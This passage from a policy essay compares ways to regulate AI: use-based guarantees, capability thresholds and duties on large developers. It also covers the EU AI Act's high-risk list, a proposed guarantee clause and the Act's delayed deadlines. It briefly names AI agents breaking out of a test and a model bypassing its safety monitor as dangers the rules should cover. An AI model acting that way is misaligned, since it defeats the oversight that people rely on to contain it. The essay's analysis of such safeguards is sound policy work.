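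Supporters of a use-based law can reply by adding a capability threshold. Listed uses would need a guarantee, and any model with sufficiently dangerous abilities would need a safety case before its developer released it or used it internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a threshold based on observed dangers would discourage companies from looking for them. The usual substitute is a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which can miss small models that become capable in other ways.

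A law could combine the approaches so that a developer can't avoid the duty by not testing its models. The developer's spending would determine whether outside evaluators must test them, and the results would determine what it has to prove. New York already uses a hybrid trigger that combines thresholds for revenue and computing.

| Danger | Guarantee for listed uses | Capability threshold | Duties on large developers |
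|---|---|---|---|
| An AI controller causes a blackout | Covered | Covered only if the model is very capable | Covered only if a large developer built it |
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Agents break out of a test | Covered only if the list includes tests | Covered if the threshold applies before release | Covered |
| Spies steal a developer's research methods | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
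| A small company releases a dangerous model | Not covered | Covered if someone tests it | Not covered |

The last row shows the main weakness of regulating only large developers. Under the earlier assumptions, renting the chips to train a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million, less than a hundredth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. They accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies. In that case, they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which guarantees for high-stakes uses would help to do.

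### What a guarantee clause would add to Europe's list

The EU's AI Act already has a list of high-risk uses. As enacted in 2024, it covers eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and welfare
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and elections

The high-risk rules also apply to AI used as a safety component in certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

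Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, and let people oversee the system and stop it. They must also make it accurate, robust and secure, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to do this. In most of the eight areas, developers check their own compliance.

The Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but this falls short of a guarantee because the developer generally chooses the thresholds and passing a test doesn't bound the chance of failure in use. Under a guarantee clause, the regulator would set the limit on that chance. The developer would have to prove that the monitor and the backup keep the system within the limit, and that the model can't bypass the monitor. It would also have to publish the world model's assumptions and report every case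 in which one proved false.

Such a clause would suit only a small part of the list, and critical infrastructure and safety-related products are the natural place to start. Engineers can specify a blackout or an overdose, but most of the eight areas concern people's rights, which are harder to specify. Researchers proved in 2016 that three common definitions of a fair risk score can't all hold at once, except in special cases. A company could get a certificate for one definition while its system violated another, so hiring and policing tools would still need audits, appeals and human judgement.

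Even the existing duties have been delayed. The Act's rules for the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A major reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, although the European Commission had requested them in 2023.

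A guarantee clause would need more demanding standards, including an agreed world model for each kind of equipment. Europe could write these standards one sector at a time, starting with power grids and medical devices, where engineers already have well-tested models and regulators set limits on failure.
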